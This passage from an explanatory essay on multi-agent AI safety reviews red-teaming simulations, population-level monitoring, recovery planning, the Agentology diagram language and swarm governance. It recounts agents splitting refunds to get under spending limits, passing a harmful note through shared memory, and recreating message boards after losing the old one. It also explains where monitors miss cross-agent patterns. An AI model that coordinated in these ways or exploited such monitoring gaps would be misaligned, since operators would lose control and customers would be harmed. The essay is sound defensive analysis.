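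The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test, including the model used. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) reports 33,924 simulated games in which groups of agents had to fund a shared target under one of five rules about the consequences. The groups ran on seven models, and each model faced the same 228 situations under every rule. One rule was the safest for six of the models. For Gemini 3 Pro, a different rule was safest, and that rule was the least safe for four of the other models. A company that tested its rules on one model and then switched to another could end up with the least safe rule.

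Some results did carry over. One of the five rules was never clearly the safest for any model in any of the 228 situations, so designers have good reason to avoid it. But each of the 7,980 combinations of model, rule and situation was tested in only four to six games. Even if a combination never failed in those games, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is between 39% and 53%. So although the study is strong evidence about overall differences between rules, it is only weak evidence that any particular combination is safe.

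Testers can deliberately widen the range of conditions they simulate. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt suggest chaos engineering, in which testers delay or corrupt messages to see whether the rest of the system keeps working. They also describe planting false or harmful content in a few agents and measuring how far it spreads through different networks. These methods make some rare conditions common enough to study. With simulation, testers don't need to list behaviours in advance, but they still have to think of the situations to test, including each disturbance they add.

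### Watching the whole system

Operators can keep collecting evidence after launch. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats safety as a statistical property of a population of agents rather than of each agent. For the refund service, operators might track the total paid per day, the number of refunds per order, and the share of refunds that are exactly £200. If that share rises from 2% to 20% in a week, someone should read the records, even if every payment looks normal.

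Such signals produce false alarms. Many orders have several refunds for a good reason, such as when a customer returns three items separately. Suppose the shop has 10,000 orders with refunds each week, and agents have split the refund on ten of them. An alarm that catches all ten but also flags 1% of the others will go off about 110 times, and only one alarm in 11 will be real. Staff who have checked ten false alarms may check the next one less carefully.

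Yang and colleagues stress that a monitor supports claims only about the interactions it covers. One that checks each agent separately may miss a pattern that spans several agents and a shared store. A monitor that covers every interaction can reveal more, but it also gathers sensitive data in one place and must itself be trustworthy. Someone also has to act before the damage becomes permanent. The shop could hold every refund for a day so that staff could cancel suspicious ones, but this would also delay refunds to honest customers.

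Logs from normal operation might also give earlier warning of how adversaries could influence a population of agents. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) uses such logs to make this forecast for agents that work in pairs, each deciding whether to escalate or dismiss an alert before seeing the other's choice. The paper models the population through averages, as physicists model a magnet. The forecast would be especially useful near a tipping point, where the group's average behaviour may still look normal. It may stop working when the agents or their tasks change, because it is fitted to past behaviour.

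### Preparing to recover

Because limits, tests and monitors can all fail, the operator also needs a way to return the system to a safe state. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) separates how a harmful state arises from how it spreads and whether agents reject or correct it. It defines an agent as being in a harmful state when the agent proposes or carries out a prohibited action. According to the paper, the text an agent has accumulated can sustain unsafe behaviour even though the model itself hasn't changed.

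Restarting the same agent with the same memory may therefore bring the problem back. The shop would have to delete the note about small refunds from the order records, remove anything the review agent remembered from it, and check the claims the agents settled in the meantime. It can do this only if the records show who wrote the note and which agents read it. Yang and colleagues identify recovery as one of the main unsolved problems in defending multi-agent systems.

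Cleaning up after agents isn't enough if the cause of their behaviour remains. OpenAI's agents started new message boards within days of losing the old one, while they still had impossible tasks and a shared server. A recovery plan should specify who can stop the agents, what to reset, and what has to change before the agents restart.

### A diagram language for interacting agents

An operator still has to decide which variables to watch, and knowing where feedback could build up helps with that choice. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from Fraunhofer FOKUS, presents Agentology, a graphical language for finding those places. Help Net Security's article *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* brought the study wider attention in January 2026.

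Agentology has two kinds of diagram. Structure diagrams show the agents, with different symbols for ordinary programs, AI agents and people, and different lines for the ways they interact. One kind of line represents coordination through a change in the environment. The analyst could draw such a line from the payment agent to the review agent on a structure diagram of the refund service to show the path of the note. Process diagrams show how events follow one another, with dashed arrows for feedback that reinforces or inhibits an earlier step.

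The study follows an existing classification in which a loop with only reinforcing feedback tends to be unstable, while a mixture of reinforcing and inhibiting feedback leads to balance. In the refund service, each quick payment could prompt another note about small refunds, and each note could lead to more split refunds. That loop has no inhibiting feedback, so the number of split refunds is a good variable to watch. The classification is only a rough guide, because groups running on the smallest model in Riedl's guessing game kept overshooting even though the feedback was corrective.

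Darius and colleagues also describe a case in which a system-level variable is misleading. In their scenario, based partly on a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, one agency's agent wrongly labels a person as high-risk. Other agencies' agents use similar data and reach the same verdict, and each treats the others' agreement as confirmation. The people affected start to avoid applying for benefits. The agencies see fewer applications, conclude that fewer people need help, and cut the budget. Anyone who watched only the number of applications would think things were improving.

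The study identifies 17 risks in seven groups, including the risk that safe components combine unsafely. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that the symbols in Agentology, their diagram language, have no formal meaning, so nobody can calculate from a diagram what the system will do. They also did not study prevention. They say the language helped them identify risks, but they designed it themselves. An analyst who doesn't know about a shared server will leave it out of an Agentology diagram as well.

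### The environment that agents share

In the refund service, one company owns the agents, the records and the gateway. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026), an essay in the magazine *Noema*, is about places where agents from many owners meet. In its imagined example, a hundred fishing boats receive a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back and ten carry on. Only the ten that ignored the warning come home with a catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time.

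The paper uses "unruly swarms" to mean populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning each agent individually, that is, by training it to act on human values. It argues that agents that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group, and that no real environment will contain only aligned agents. It concludes that society should invest as seriously in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact as in the agents themselves.

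The evidence supports much of this. Preventing the harm in the split refunds, and to a large extent in July, meant changing something the agents shared. The fishing boats have a different problem. Each captain knows what he is doing, and the bad result comes from the captains' incentives. A fine would solve that problem, but the shop's agents had no bad incentive for a fine to remove.

The agents still matter just as much. Bariach and Law themselves say that training safe agents remains essential. Hagag and colleagues found that the same arrangement can be far safer with one model than with another. The games in *Institutional Red-Teaming* suggest that how well even a good rule works depends on which agents are subject to it. A designer can set a spending cap without knowing the agents, but has to know a lot about them to choose a rule that works by influencing their decisions.

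The hardest question for open environments is who would set the limits. A shop can put a gateway in front of its own bank account, but no single owner can do the same for agents that trade with one another across many companies. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes across platforms. He would prefer an arrangement more like markets, in which different institutions hold different powers. He would judge an arrangement by whether a person harmed by the combined effect of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right.
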